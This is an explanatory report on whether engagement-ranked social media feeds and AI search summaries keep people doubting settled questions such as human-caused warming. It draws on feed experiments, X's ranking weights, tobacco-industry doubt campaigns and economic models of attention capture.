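# How engagement-ranked feeds and AI summaries affect public belief about settled questions

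## Feeds, summaries and what counts as a settled question

A social media feed is the list of posts that a platform shows a user who opens its app or site. Most large platforms order that list by engagement-based ranking, in which a program predicts how likely the user is to click on, reply to, share, like or keep watching each post, and puts the posts with the strongest predictions at the top. The older chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Search engines and chatbots now often show an answer called a generative summary, either above a list of links or in place of one. A language model, which is a program that has learned to write from very large amounts of text, writes the summary.

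Critics worry that systems built to hold attention keep people undecided or divided over questions the evidence has settled, such as whether humans cause current climate warming. Others think feeds have little effect on what people believe.

Experiments so far offer some evidence for both sides. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) compares two of them. During the 2020 US election, researchers changed volunteers' Facebook and Instagram feeds. This changed which posts the volunteers saw, but the researchers detected no shift in several of their political attitudes over three months. A later experiment on X, formerly Twitter, found that the ranked feed raised engagement and shifted some political opinions compared with the chronological feed. According to Nature Asia's summary, the X study had nearly 5,000 users and the shift was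 in a conservative direction. Clementson argues that both experiments leave out how ranking affects the people who post. They learn which posts spread, so a feed could have little effect on its readers in three months and still change what there is to read.

These results also bear only indirectly on settled questions. The opinions that changed on X were about policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine, according to the abstract quoted in *The Political effects of X's feed algorithms* (LaStoria, 2026). Someone can change their mind about all three without changing any belief about climate or vaccines.

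### How a feed orders posts

A feed starts by gathering candidate posts. X, which publishes code for its feed, says it takes them from accounts the user follows and from a retrieval program that searches everything else on the platform. A large platform has too many posts to run its best model on all of them, so a stage that needs less computing power usually narrows them down first. At LinkedIn, the professional network, this stage passes a few hundred candidates to the main ranker. *Connected Content Retriever* (Gupta, 2026) describes a better version of this stage, with success measured by the time people spent on content in the feed, which rose by 2.5%.

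Next, a model estimates how likely the user is to react to each candidate in each of several ways. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) illustrates this step with a small replica of X's ranker. The replica takes in 18 facts about the account, the post and the time of day, and outputs the probabilities of a reply, a retweet, a like and a quote.

The ranker then adds the probabilities up, giving some reactions more weight than others:

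$$S = \sum_k w_k \, p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of reaction $k$, $w_k$ is the weight the platform gives that reaction, and $S$ is the post's score. In August 2026 X published new details of its signals. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, lists the weights that a Business Insider reporter found in the code. Copying a post's link to share it counts for about 20 points. A reply, a quote or a share by private message counts for about 5, a follow for 4, a repost for 1 and a like for 0.5.

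Weights like these can reverse the order that likes alone would give. Suppose one post explains a scientific finding and has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. Its score is 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.10. Another post disputes the finding and has a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply. Its score is 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.27, so it ranks higher even though fewer people would like it. A post's accuracy affects this score only through people's reactions to it. These numbers are invented, and it would take data to find out whether real posts that dispute findings draw more replies.

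Some reactions count against a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, an analysis of the code that Twitter released in 2023, noted that a predicted "not interested" click carried a high weight, which gives users some control over what they see. It also warned that platforms change their weights often, so any published set may soon be out of date.

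The platform sorts the candidates by score, adjusts for things like recency, and shows the list. It then records what the user did and uses that record to train its next predictions. The record is ambiguous because a reply can be furious or grateful. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) reports a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* which found that X's feed favours posts at odds with its users' stated values. The researchers suggest this probably happens because people argue with posts they dislike, and the feed then shows them more of the same.

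A platform can choose other reactions to predict. In October 2026 Elon Musk said that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether a user reads a post to the end, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Such a feed might depend less on quarrels, but it would still rank posts by engagement, since reading time does not measure whether the reader came away with a true belief.

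### How a summary comes about

A generative summary also involves choosing among sources, but the choosing is harder to see. Suppose somebody asks a search engine whether humans are causing global warming. The system first retrieves: it turns the question into one or more searches and fetches passages that match. It then selects the few passages that the language model will work from. The model compresses these into a paragraph or two, and in doing so it settles on a wording. In practice a model compresses and words in a single pass, though it helps to keep the two apart, because different things go wrong in each. (Some answers involve no retrieval at all, and the model writes from what it absorbed in training.)

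Suppose the search returns ten passages, of which nine accept that humans cause the warming and one rejects it. If the selection step keeps one of each for variety, later steps cannot restore the nine-to-one proportion. If all ten are kept, the compression step can still lose the proportion in a sentence such as "some scientists blame human activity, while others point to natural cycles". Either way, the reader gets false balance, in which an established finding and its rejection are presented as comparably credible. The summary can also keep the right finding but soften the verb, so that "humans cause" becomes "human activity may contribute to". This hedging is an error only where the evidence supports the firmer wording.

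An AI summary gives readers a finished assessment of the sources, usually without showing the passages it left out, whereas a feed leaves them to weigh separate posts themselves. A summary could therefore give readers the answer to a settled question faster than any feed, but it could also make the answer unclear to someone who would have found it in the first link.

### Which questions count as settled

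In this report, a settled question is a factual question on which the relevant experts agree and the evidence is strong. Whether humans are causing the current warming is a clear example. Climate scientists agree that they are, and several independent lines of evidence support this. How much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause is less settled, and experts give a range of estimates.

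Both halves of the definition are necessary. Experts sometimes agree based on weak evidence and later turn out to be wrong. And if agreement were the only test, anyone with enough money could unsettle a question by paying a few experts to dissent.

Whether a daily glass of wine protects the heart is a borderline case. Observational studies long found less heart disease among light drinkers than among people who don't drink. Later work, some of it using genetic differences between people, suggests that much of the gap reflects who abstains and why, and researchers still argue about the rest. Someone who gives the claim a 40% chance of being true isn't obviously wrong, and a summary full of "may" and "perhaps" describes the evidence fairly. The same wording would mislead if the question were whether heavy drinking damages health, which is settled. Whether a researcher is measuring belief about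 a settled question therefore depends largely on the exact claim they ask people about.

### Uncertainty, disagreement and how to score them

Complaints about feeds tend to run together four outcomes that need separate measurements. Take the claim that humans cause the current warming.

One person can be uncertain about a claim, for example by giving it a 50% chance of being true. Factual disagreement takes at least two people with firm, opposing beliefs, such as one who gives the claim a 95% chance and another who gives it 5%. Neither of them is uncertain, so a survey that asks only how sure people feel would miss their disagreement.

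Perceived consensus is what a person thinks experts, or other people, believe. It can be wrong even when the person is right about the fact itself. For example, a woman may be sure that humans are warming the planet but think that climate scientists are evenly split on the question, perhaps because she keeps seeing them argue with critics online. As a result, she may expect little support for acting on what she knows.

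Affective polarization is the gap between a person's warmth towards their own party and their warmth towards the other one, which surveys usually measure with ratings from 0 to 100. It doesn't require disagreement about facts, since two neighbours can detest each other's parties and agree completely about the climate. In the X experiment, according to the abstract quoted by LaStoria, turning on the ranked feed moved opinions, but neither turning it on nor turning it off significantly affected affective polarization. A finding of no change in hostility therefore leaves open whether beliefs changed, and vice versa.

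The Brier score is a convenient common measure for beliefs about facts. It is the squared difference between the probability a person gives a claim and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. On a true claim, someone who says 90% scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, and someone who says 10% scores (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81.

Now compare two populations, again on a true claim. In one, everybody believes it at 50%, and the average score is 0.25. In the other, half the people believe it at 90% and half at 10%. The average belief is still 50%, but the average score is (0.01 + 0.81) / 2 = 0.41. A poll that reported only the average belief could not tell these populations apart, though the divided one is much further from the truth. The general rule for a true claim is

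$$\text{average score} = (1 - m)^2 + v$$

where $m$ is the average belief and $v$ is the variance, the average squared distance of individual beliefs from $m$. Both populations have 0.25 from the first term. The divided one adds 0.16 from the second.

The score also rewards candour. A person who believes a claim at probability $p$ but states $q$ can expect a score of $p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$. This is smallest, and therefore best, when $q = p$, so exaggerating or feigning doubt makes the expected score worse.

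It needs a known answer, however, so it can't be used on open questions until they are settled. It can cover perceived consensus if the claim is about what experts think, but it doesn't apply to affective polarization, because dislike isn't a probability.

### Doubt as a product and doubt as a side effect

The fear that a settled question can be kept open is older than social media, and much of it comes from the history of cigarettes. In 1954 the six major US manufacturers set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. It offered well-paid work to scientists willing to cast doubt on the evidence that smoking kills, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*. The best-known statement of this approach is a 1969 memo whose most famous line is "Doubt is our product". The archive record in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* lists the memo among the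 papers of Brown & Williamson, a cigarette company.

In May 1972 Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade body, described the method more exactly in a memo to its president. According to SourceWatch, he wrote that the industry's strategy over the previous two decades had consisted of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". The industry did not have to convince smokers that cigarettes were safe. Lowering a smoker's confidence that smoking causes cancer from 90% to 50% raises their Brier score from 0.01 to 0.25, and 50% may be enough for someone who would rather not quit.

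The tobacco industry's internal papers document this intention. *JAMA* published a series on them in 1995, drawing on documents from an anonymous source, from Congress and from a former officer of British American Tobacco. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), one of the series, examined how the industry's lawyers helped choose which scientific projects to fund, an early case of shaping belief by selecting evidence. When the lawsuits came, the companies changed their story. In Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007), the Stanford historian Robert Proctor said they were now arguing that everyone had always known smoking was harmful, so smokers had only themselves to blame.

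In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced how a small group of scientists helped to contest the evidence on smoking and later on acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. Their book is a large part of why people who study feeds look for manufactured uncertainty, meaning doubt about a settled question that comes from how a person or system selects or presents the evidence.

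That definition leaves out intention because a ranking formula can produce doubt that nobody intended. Ranking on X had a small unplanned effect, though on tone rather than belief. In July 2026 X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said the ranking had lacked data on which users follow each other. Friends therefore appeared less often among the replies, and the section felt "more like a battleground", until the company changed the ranking, as Ammon News' *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground* (2026) reports.

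It is getting harder to tell from outside whether a company is creating doubt deliberately or as a side effect. According to Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a commentary from a German media research institute, earlier versions of X's code openly favoured Musk's own posts. In the newer version, the institute argues, such preferences are inside a model trained on likes, replies and retweets to learn what attracts attention. A reader of the code would find no instruction to favour anyone. The case against the tobacco companies could rest on their own memos, but evidence about doubt as a side effect has to come from comparing what people see and believe under different rankings. If a company learns that its feed leaves people confused about a settled question and keeps the feed because it is profitable, the confusion is no longer accidental.

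## The case that platforms gain by delaying answers

A platform funded by advertising earns money only while people are using it. Someone who gets an answer at once may close the app, and the platform loses the ads it would have shown them. Advertising brought in 97% of Facebook's revenue and 92% of Twitter's in the first quarter of 2022, as Koh and Sanguanmoo (2022) note in *Attention Capture*, a theoretical study of how information holds people's attention. On this view, ranking posts by attention may favor those that leave questions open.

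A platform that delays answers must still give enough of them, soon enough, to keep its users, because people who never learn anything from it have no reason to open it. Economists have worked out how much delay an idealized user would tolerate and what she would believe at the end. Their results support only part of the complaint against platforms. The user does wait too long, but she leaves knowing more than she would have bothered to find out for herself.

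### A platform and a user who can leave

*Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2026) models one platform and one user. The user has to make a choice, and the best choice depends on a fact she doesn't know. At every moment she can either stop and choose or stay and learn more. Each unit of time she stays lowers her payoff by $\kappa$, and $\chi$ is the most information she can process per unit of time.

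The platform decides what the user sees and when. It knows what she believes, what the right choice is worth to her and how much she minds waiting. It can send her any stream of signals, but she understands how it picks them and updates her belief correctly. The platform therefore can't push her belief in a direction of its choosing. Before any signal arrives, the average of the beliefs that signal might produce equals the belief she already has.

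Information here means a fall in uncertainty. For a question with two possible answers, a standard measure of uncertainty is Shannon's entropy,

$$h(q) = -q \ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

where $q$ is the probability she gives to one of the answers. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is highest at $q = 0.5$, where it is 0.693 nats, and it is zero when she is certain.

Two conditions limit what the platform can do. Write $q_0$ for her belief on arrival, $q$ for her belief when she leaves, $T$ for the time she spends and $u(q)$ for the value of the best choice she can make with belief $q$. She will stay only if the expected improvement in her choice covers the cost of her time, so $E[u(q)] - u(q_0) \ge \kappa E[T]$. And she can't learn faster than her capacity allows, so $E[h(q_0) - h(q)] \le \chi E[T]$. Together these give

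$$\frac{\kappa}{\chi}\,E[h(q_0) - h(q)] \;\le\; E[u(q)] - u(q_0)$$

Suppose advertisers pay the platform in proportion to the total information she processes, which in this model is equivalent to the time she spends learning. The platform then raises the left side until the two sides are equal. At that point, the information is worth exactly as much to her as the time she gives up for it. Hébert and Zhong conclude that she is no better off than if she could get no information at all, even though she could leave at any time.

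The platform achieves this through a method called dilution. It decides how much a user should know when she leaves and puts all of that information into a single decisive signal. The signal has the same small chance of arriving at every moment, and she learns nothing until it does. The arrival rate is $\alpha = \chi / E[h(q_0) - h(q)]$, so a more informative signal arrives less often. Because the chance never changes, her expected remaining wait is the same after an hour as it was at the start, so if starting was just worthwhile, continuing is too.

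Releasing evidence steadily would work less well for the platform, because her belief would climb gradually and she would be sure enough to leave well before the platform wanted her to. Hébert and Zhong prove that with two possible answers and a ban on sudden jumps in belief, the platform can do no better than give her the information she would have picked for herself, so she keeps the whole benefit. The bad outcome for the user therefore depends on the platform being able to move her from doubt to confidence in one step.

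They also find that the platform earns just as much if it can't commit to a plan. A ranking program that keeps learning from clicks might drift away from what its designers promised, and a sensible user would expect that. Without commitment, the user must stay exactly as uncertain while she waits as she was when she arrived. If she became more certain, the remaining information would no longer be worth her time and she would leave. If she became less certain, the remaining information would be worth more than her time, and the platform would be tempted to slow down and keep her longer.

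For someone who starts at 50%, this means staying at 50%. If someone starts at 40%, her belief can also flip between 40% and 60%, which are equally uncertain, several times before the decisive signal comes. Hébert and Zhong compare such signals to news stories with sensational claims, which should change a reader's mind a lot or not at all.

### A worked example

Suppose a question has two answers that the user thinks equally likely. Picking the right one is worth 1 to her and picking the wrong one is worth 0. A unit of time costs her 1, and in that time she can process one nat. (Hébert and Zhong's own example doubles the payoffs and the time cost, which leaves the beliefs and waiting times the same.)

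Take first a user who controls her own information. Each extra point of confidence is worth the same to her, but costs more and more to get: at confidence $q$, the cost per unit of confidence is $\ln(q/(1-q))$ nats. That reaches 1 when the odds are $e$ to 1, so she stops at

$$q = \frac{e}{1+e} = 0.731$$

Her entropy has fallen from 0.693 to 0.582, which took 0.111 units of time. Her chance of choosing correctly has risen by 0.231. She is 0.231 − 0.111 = 0.120 better off than if she had guessed.

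The platform instead looks for the confidence level at which she gains nothing:

$$q - 0.5 = 0.693 - h(q)$$

The solution is $q = 0.924$. Her entropy falls by 0.424 to 0.269, so the signal takes 0.424 units of time to arrive on average. It also raises her chance of choosing correctly by 0.424, so her net gain is zero. She gets the information she would have chosen if waiting had reduced her payoff by only 40% as much as it does.

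The signal arrives at a rate of 1/0.424 = 2.36 per unit of time, so the share of users still waiting at time $t$ is $e^{-2.36t}$, or 62% at time 0.2. If the signals a user would choose for herself also came as jumps, their rate would be 9.01, and only 16% of users would still be waiting at time 0.2. This comparison assumes jumps, but she could also learn gradually and get the same benefit on average.

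### Delay, then confidence

The example supports the claim that a platform can profit by keeping people undecided. At time 0.2, nearly four times as many people are undecided as would be if they controlled their own information. But the doubt fades quickly, with 9% of users still undecided after one unit of time and about 1% after two.

Those who have left are better informed than they would otherwise have been. Suppose many users start at 50% on a true claim. Once all of them have had their signal, 92% believe the claim with 92% confidence, and the other 8% reject it just as firmly. Their average Brier score, where lower is more accurate, is 0.07. If they had controlled their own information, 73% would have leaned the right way and 27% the wrong way, for an average of 0.20. Even at time 0.2, when most of the platform's users are still at 50%, the average across all its users is 0.18, against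 0.21 for people who chose for themselves, because the minority who have had the signal are so much more accurate.

By "extreme" beliefs, Hébert and Zhong mean beliefs close to certainty, and in their model such beliefs are usually right. In an earlier version of the paper, Hébert and Zhong (2025) presented the result as an explanation of the rabbit holes and polarization that critics blame on recommendation algorithms. In the 2026 version they are more cautious and write that the result "echoes" the observation about rabbit holes. The caution seems right, since the same equations describe a teacher who keeps an exam-minded student in class longer than the student would like, and the student learns more.

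In the model, a survey of only active users would also be misleading. Everyone who has had an answer leaves, so the people using the platform at any moment are all at 50%, even while the wider population is becoming well informed.

The delay takes only time from users who wait for the signal, but it can leave lasting doubt if something interrupts them first. Suppose, as an addition to the model, that users leave for unrelated reasons after one unit of time on average and don't return to the question. About 30% of the platform's users would then never get their answer, compared with 10% of people following the 73% plan.

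### When advertisers pay for something else

So far the platform has earned money from all of a user's attention. Hébert and Zhong also consider a platform that earns money only from her attention to material with no bearing on her question, such as sponsored posts that look like ordinary ones. If entropy measures her capacity, the platform gives her exactly the useful information she would have chosen for herself, and mixes in irrelevant material until the whole is barely worth her time.

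With the numbers above, she again leaves at 73% confidence with a net gain of zero. She now waits 0.231 units on average, spending 0.111 on the question and 0.120 on things she never wanted to know. The added material is noise only in that it doesn't help her choose; it doesn't mislead her about the answer.

How a platform earns its money therefore affects what its users believe. A platform that profits from all attention explores a user's question in depth, while one that profits from clicks on advertisements pads out an ordinary answer. Neither platform does best by leaving users permanently unsure. Later sections consider rewarding platforms for something else.

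### How much rests on the assumptions

The model applies only to people who start out unsure. In the example, someone who arrives more than 73% confident in either answer leaves at once, because no stream of signals could be worth her time. A person who already thinks it 80% likely that humans are warming the planet would therefore leave at once.

The stakes matter even more. If the right choice is worth 0.1 instead of 1, the platform can take her only from 50% to about 55%, and can keep her on the platform for only 0.005 units of time. Few people make personal decisions that depend on what causes climate change, so the practical value of an answer to that kind of question may be close to zero. Hébert and Zhong allow for this by letting the user value knowledge for its own sake. The argument then depends on the user's curiosity, which the model assumes.

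Another large assumption in the model is that the user knows how the platform selects what she sees, so she interprets a post correctly even when the platform chose it to keep her there. Real users don't have that knowledge. Someone who mistook ten posts disputing a finding for a fair sample of the evidence could become firmly wrong, and the model doesn't account for this. It also leaves out other users and their arguments in the replies.

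Real platforms also know less about their users than the platform in the model does. The ideal plan leaves the user with no gain, so the platform loses her if it even slightly underestimates the value of her time. If her time is worth 1.1 and the platform thinks it is worth 1, she never starts. A platform that can't tell its patient users from its impatient ones has to answer faster than it would in the model or lose the impatient ones.

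Finally, real people may stay on a platform for reasons that a perfectly rational user wouldn't have. Hébert and Zhong contrast their explanation with one by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who attribute heavy use that brings little benefit to preferences that change from moment to moment. That account explains at least as well why someone who meant to look for five minutes stayed for an hour, and it doesn't require the platform to withhold an answer.

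### No limit on learning, and the effect of a rival

If the user can take in any amount of information at once, the platform offers her the whole truth instead of stopping at 92%. That is the most valuable thing it has, so it makes her wait for it. In the example, certainty is worth 0.5 more than a guess, so she will wait 0.5 units on average. If she chose the timing herself, she would learn the truth immediately.

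| Who controls the information | Confidence on leaving | Average time | User's net gain | Undecided at time 0.2 | Average Brier score after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user, with limited capacity | 73% | 0.111 | 0.120 | 16% | 0.20 |
| A platform that earns from all attention | 92% | 0.424 | 0 | 62% | 0.07 |
| A platform that earns from irrelevant attention | 73% | 0.231 | 0 | 42% | 0.20 |
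| A platform, with no limit on capacity | 100% | 0.500 | 0 | 67% | 0 |

The undecided shares assume that information arrives as a single jump at a constant rate.

Koh and Sanguanmoo study this unlimited case and show that many timings are possible. If each extra minute of attention is worth less to the platform than the one before, it does best to reveal the truth at a fixed time. If each extra minute is worth more, it does best with a constant chance of revealing the truth at each moment. Other patterns fall in between, such as a run of advertisements. The user learns nothing while each one plays, and afterwards she either gets the answer or sees another. Because she can't recover the time she has already spent, she may rationally stay even if she would have done better never to start.

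They also show that a platform can produce any feasible pattern of waiting while making a user less certain the longer she stays. Suppose she starts out 80% sure that a claim is true. If it is true, the platform confirms it at once three times in four. If it is false, the platform stays silent. Silence is therefore evidence against the claim, and a user who hears nothing should drop from 80% to 50%. If the claim is true, a quarter of such users become less sure of it, although nobody has told them anything false. This is the closest these models come to manufactured uncertainty, and here too anyone who waits eventually learns the truth.

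The argument so far assumes that the user has no other source. *Dynamic Competition for Attention* (Knoepfle, 2024) compares a single source with several. The single source behaves much as described above. If each visit lowers the user's payoff by 0.05 and the full answer raises it by 0.5, the source gives her a 10% chance of the answer on each visit, so she needs ten visits on average. Knoepfle likens this to online recipes and tutorials, whose titles promise a particular piece of information that is buried somewhere in the page.

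If a second source also has the whole answer, both sources give it immediately, because users would not visit the slower one, and the user learns it in one visit. This is a serious problem for the idea that platforms profit by keeping settled questions open, because when experts agree and have published their reasons, no platform is the only source of the answer.

Sources that each hold a different part of the evidence keep some power to delay. Under a condition that roughly means their information overlaps, each attracts attention in proportion to what it adds once the user has heard from all the others. For example, a user might want to estimate how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, with a loss equal to the square of her error. Her precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, starts at 1, and the sources add 4 between them. By Knoepfle's formula, a single source holding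 all the information takes 0.80 units of her attention. Two equal sources take 0.27 together, and four take 0.20. She learns the same amount in each case, and most of the reduction in attention comes from adding a second source.

Competition between sources can also fail to get a user an answer. Knoepfle gives the example of two sources that each know the result of one coin toss, and a user who wants to know whether the results match. Either result is useless without the other. The user expects that once she has one, the other source will make her wait until the delay cancels out the full value of the answer, so she never starts.

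A rival source also helps only if the user knows about it and trusts it. In Knoepfle's model, the user sees every offer before choosing and knows how much information each source has. Someone scrolling through a feed may not be looking for an answer, and someone who thinks climate scientists are dishonest won't regard their reports as a rival source. For such people, the platform may be close to a monopoly even on a question that an encyclopedia could quickly settle.

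### When people enjoy not knowing

In all these models, waiting makes people worse off, yet people pay to watch football matches whose results they could read afterwards for free. *Suspense and Surprise* (Ely, Frankel and Kamenica, 2015) models an audience that enjoys having its beliefs change. A moment has more suspense when the audience's next belief has a higher variance, meaning that beliefs could soon change a lot, and more surprise when the current belief is further from the last one.

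In the suspense model, the best mystery novel keeps the reader leaning towards guilt or innocence, and each chapter may bring a twist that reverses that leaning. According to an excerpt in Marginal Revolution's *An economic model of the mystery novel, and are sports suspense-optimal?* (2015), the twists become rarer but more dramatic as the book goes on. Under dilution, by contrast, a user who starts at 50% stays there until the answer comes. The suspense model looks more like a feed in which one post seems to settle a matter and the next seems to reopen it.

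Suspense is limited, though. In Dubner's *How to Create Suspense*, Ely describes the ability to change someone's beliefs as a scarce resource that an entertainer has to ration. If a question has two possible answers, and the audience starts at probability $p$ for one of them and ends up certain, the expected squared changes in its belief add up to $p(1-p)$, however the author spreads them out. That total is 0.25 for an audience that starts at 50%, but only 0.0475 for one that starts at 95%. An audience that knows a question is settled can therefore get little suspense from it, while one that wrongly thinks it is open can get plenty. This gives anyone selling suspense a reason to present settled questions as open.

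Several studies suggest that people respond to suspense in this sense. In *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021), the theory accounted for how much suspense players felt in a task based on blackjack. In *Unscripted Drama*, Buraimo, Forrest and colleagues (2020) analyzed close to 50,000 minute-by-minute observations of English Premier League television audiences and found that suspense and surprise partly drove demand. The economist Joshua Tasoff and co-authors searched for the way of revealing information in a game that would keep people playing longest, and estimated that it would raise play by 43% of the gap between winners and losers.

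Games and matches show that uncertainty can hold attention, but their outcomes are uncertain to everyone until the end and then become public. This isn't evidence that people enjoy being kept in doubt about vaccines or the climate, where a wrong belief can do harm and no final event ends the doubt.

Unlike a novelist, a platform can raise a new question once it has answered one. As long as new questions are plentiful, it may earn more by satisfying someone's curiosity and moving on than by dragging out an old dispute.

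### A recommender that aims at curiosity

*When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (Li and Tuzhilin, 2026) reports a large field test of a recommender built on this principle. It draws on a psychological theory that curiosity comes from noticing a gap between what one knows and what one wants to know. The recommender represents each video as a list of numbers learned from the video's features, and each viewer as a similar list computed from what they have watched. It uses the distance between the two lists as its estimate of the information gap, $g$.

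Two other quantities adjust it. Context, $f$, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the viewer has already watched that resembles the video. The reference gap, $\tau$, is the average size of the gaps they have met lately, with recent ones counting for more. The curiosity score is

$$C = f \cdot \exp\left(-\frac{(g - \tau(1-f))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly curiosity fades away from its peak. With $\tau = 4$ and $f = 0.5$, the score is highest at a distance of 2. With $f = 0.8$ the peak moves in to 0.8, because someone who knows a subject well notices finer differences. With $f = 0$ the score is zero at every distance, since a person who knows nothing about a subject can't tell what they are missing.

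Li and Tuzhilin first compared the score with how 283 participants, whose answers they kept, rated their own curiosity about films. The score correlated with those ratings at 0.64 when the researchers set the sizes of the gaps by design, and at 0.60 when the program computed them. Three older measures, of unexpectedness, variety-seeking and arousal, correlated at between 0.59 and 0.61. The computed version, which is the one a platform could use, therefore did about as well as the older measures on this test. It also captured a pattern they miss, which is that the most intriguing gap was smaller for more familiar kinds of films.

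The field test ran for one month in 2021 on one of Asia's largest video-streaming platforms. The researchers divided 516,201 users into two groups. One group kept the platform's existing ranking, and the other got the same ranking with a simplified curiosity score added. Over nearly 27 million recommendations, the curiosity score raised the share that users clicked by 2.75 percentage points and the share they watched to the end by 1.97 points. Viewing time rose by 0.71 minutes per recommendation, about a quarter of the length of an average video. The effect was larger for people with longer viewing histories and much weaker for those over 60. The platform has since adopted the system and still uses it.

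This is good evidence that a platform can make money by arousing curiosity. It provides very little evidence about factual questions, because the gap in the formula is a distance between videos and doesn't involve any question a viewer could get right or wrong. The researchers recorded clicks and viewing but didn't ask anyone what they believed. Their score also applies only to videos a person hasn't seen, so watching one removes it from consideration. More people finished the videos they started, which is hard to reconcile with a system that profits by withholding the ending.

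Li and Tuzhilin suggest trying the method on search, education and news feeds. They also mention in passing headlines that withhold the key fact so that readers will click to find it, an existing news practice much closer to delaying an answer. To learn whether such headlines leave people unsure of settled facts, researchers would have to show some readers a headline that states the fact and others one that withholds it, then ask both groups what they believe, including readers who never clicked.

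## The case that ranking by reactions keeps people in dispute

A platform can hold attention without withholding answers, because people who are already sure of opposite answers will argue about them. A ranking system can't easily distinguish furious replies from grateful ones, so it counts time spent arguing as interest. On this view, ranking by reactions mainly prolongs conflict. The people it affects are already confident, and their feeds are full of people who confidently disagree with them, whereas the users in the models of delay stay at 50% while they wait for an answer.

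Early evidence came from counting reactions. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that posts about political opponents were especially engaging on Facebook and Twitter in the years before the 2020 US election. Their data were correlational, so they couldn't tell how much the platforms' ranking contributed. Ranking's effect is hard to isolate because people who follow angry accounts will see angry posts and react to them under any ranking.

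### Twitter's ranking against the newest posts

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared two feeds for each person to separate the effect of the ranking from that of users' own choices. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 US Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user, covering the screen while it did so. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts the user followed. They then showed the user all of these tweets in random order and asked what emotions each one expressed, how it made the user feel and whether the user wanted to see tweets like it. If the tweet was political, they also asked how the user now felt about each political side.

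Ranked tweets were angrier and more hostile than tweets in the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues measured the differences in standard deviations, based on how much the chronological tweets varied. Anger in the tweets was higher by 0.47 overall and by 0.75 among political tweets. Partisanship and hostility towards political opponents were each higher by 0.24. Ranked political tweets left users feeling worse about the other side, by 0.17, and slightly better about their own, by 0.08. The researchers had expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, since platforms test their feeds for whether users come back. Users did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

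When asked what they wanted to see, users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, by 0.06, but rated the ranked political tweets lower than the chronological political tweets, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed.

The audit shows that, on politics, a ranker trained on reactions picks different tweets from the ones users would pick if asked. A defender of ranking could argue, as economists often do, that behavior is better evidence of what people want than a survey. People may say no to political fights because that sounds respectable, and the audit can't rule this out.

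What they would pick isn't especially peaceful either. When the researchers re-ranked each user's twenty or so tweets by the user's own answers, the top ten contained less anger and less hostility. Nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Users seem to have objected to being attacked more than to attacks. (About half of the tweets available for this exercise came from the engagement ranking, so there may have been few civil posts by opponents to choose from.)

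The audit covered feeds at one moment, and the ranking also influences the chronological feed. Users follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them, and people who post learn what spreads. Both would make the audit understate the long-run effect. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

### Why replies matter so much

In 2023 Twitter gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked at whether arguments in the replies could influence the whole feed. Their paper, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, is the one mentioned earlier that found X promoting posts at odds with its users' values.

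In September and October 2024, researchers collected two feeds from each of 715 US users of X: "For You", which X ranks, and "Following", which holds posts from accounts the user follows. They measured how much each user cared about 19 personal values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature. A language model trained on human ratings scored the posts for the same values. Among posts from followed accounts, those about obeying rules, keeping society safe and tradition were more likely to reach the "For You" feed, while those about caring, dependability and protecting nature were less likely to.

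Finally, they compared each person's ordering of the 19 values with the ordering in the posts. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, at 0.30, with no difference between the parties. The values that X promoted were slightly opposed to people's own, at −0.15 on average.

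| Users' own values compared with the values in posts that | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| X promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| X promoted, in a repeat of the study | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values. Only replies went against users' values, and only among Democrats. *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, Stanford's summary for the public, says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the study's figures don't support that for likes or reposts.

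Replies made up only 6.8% of reactions, but each reply counts 27 times as much as a like. If all the other reactions were likes, replies would carry about two-thirds of the total weight. Epstein and colleagues propose a loop in which Democrats reply to posts that offend them, and X's ranker treats the replies as interest and shows them more such posts.

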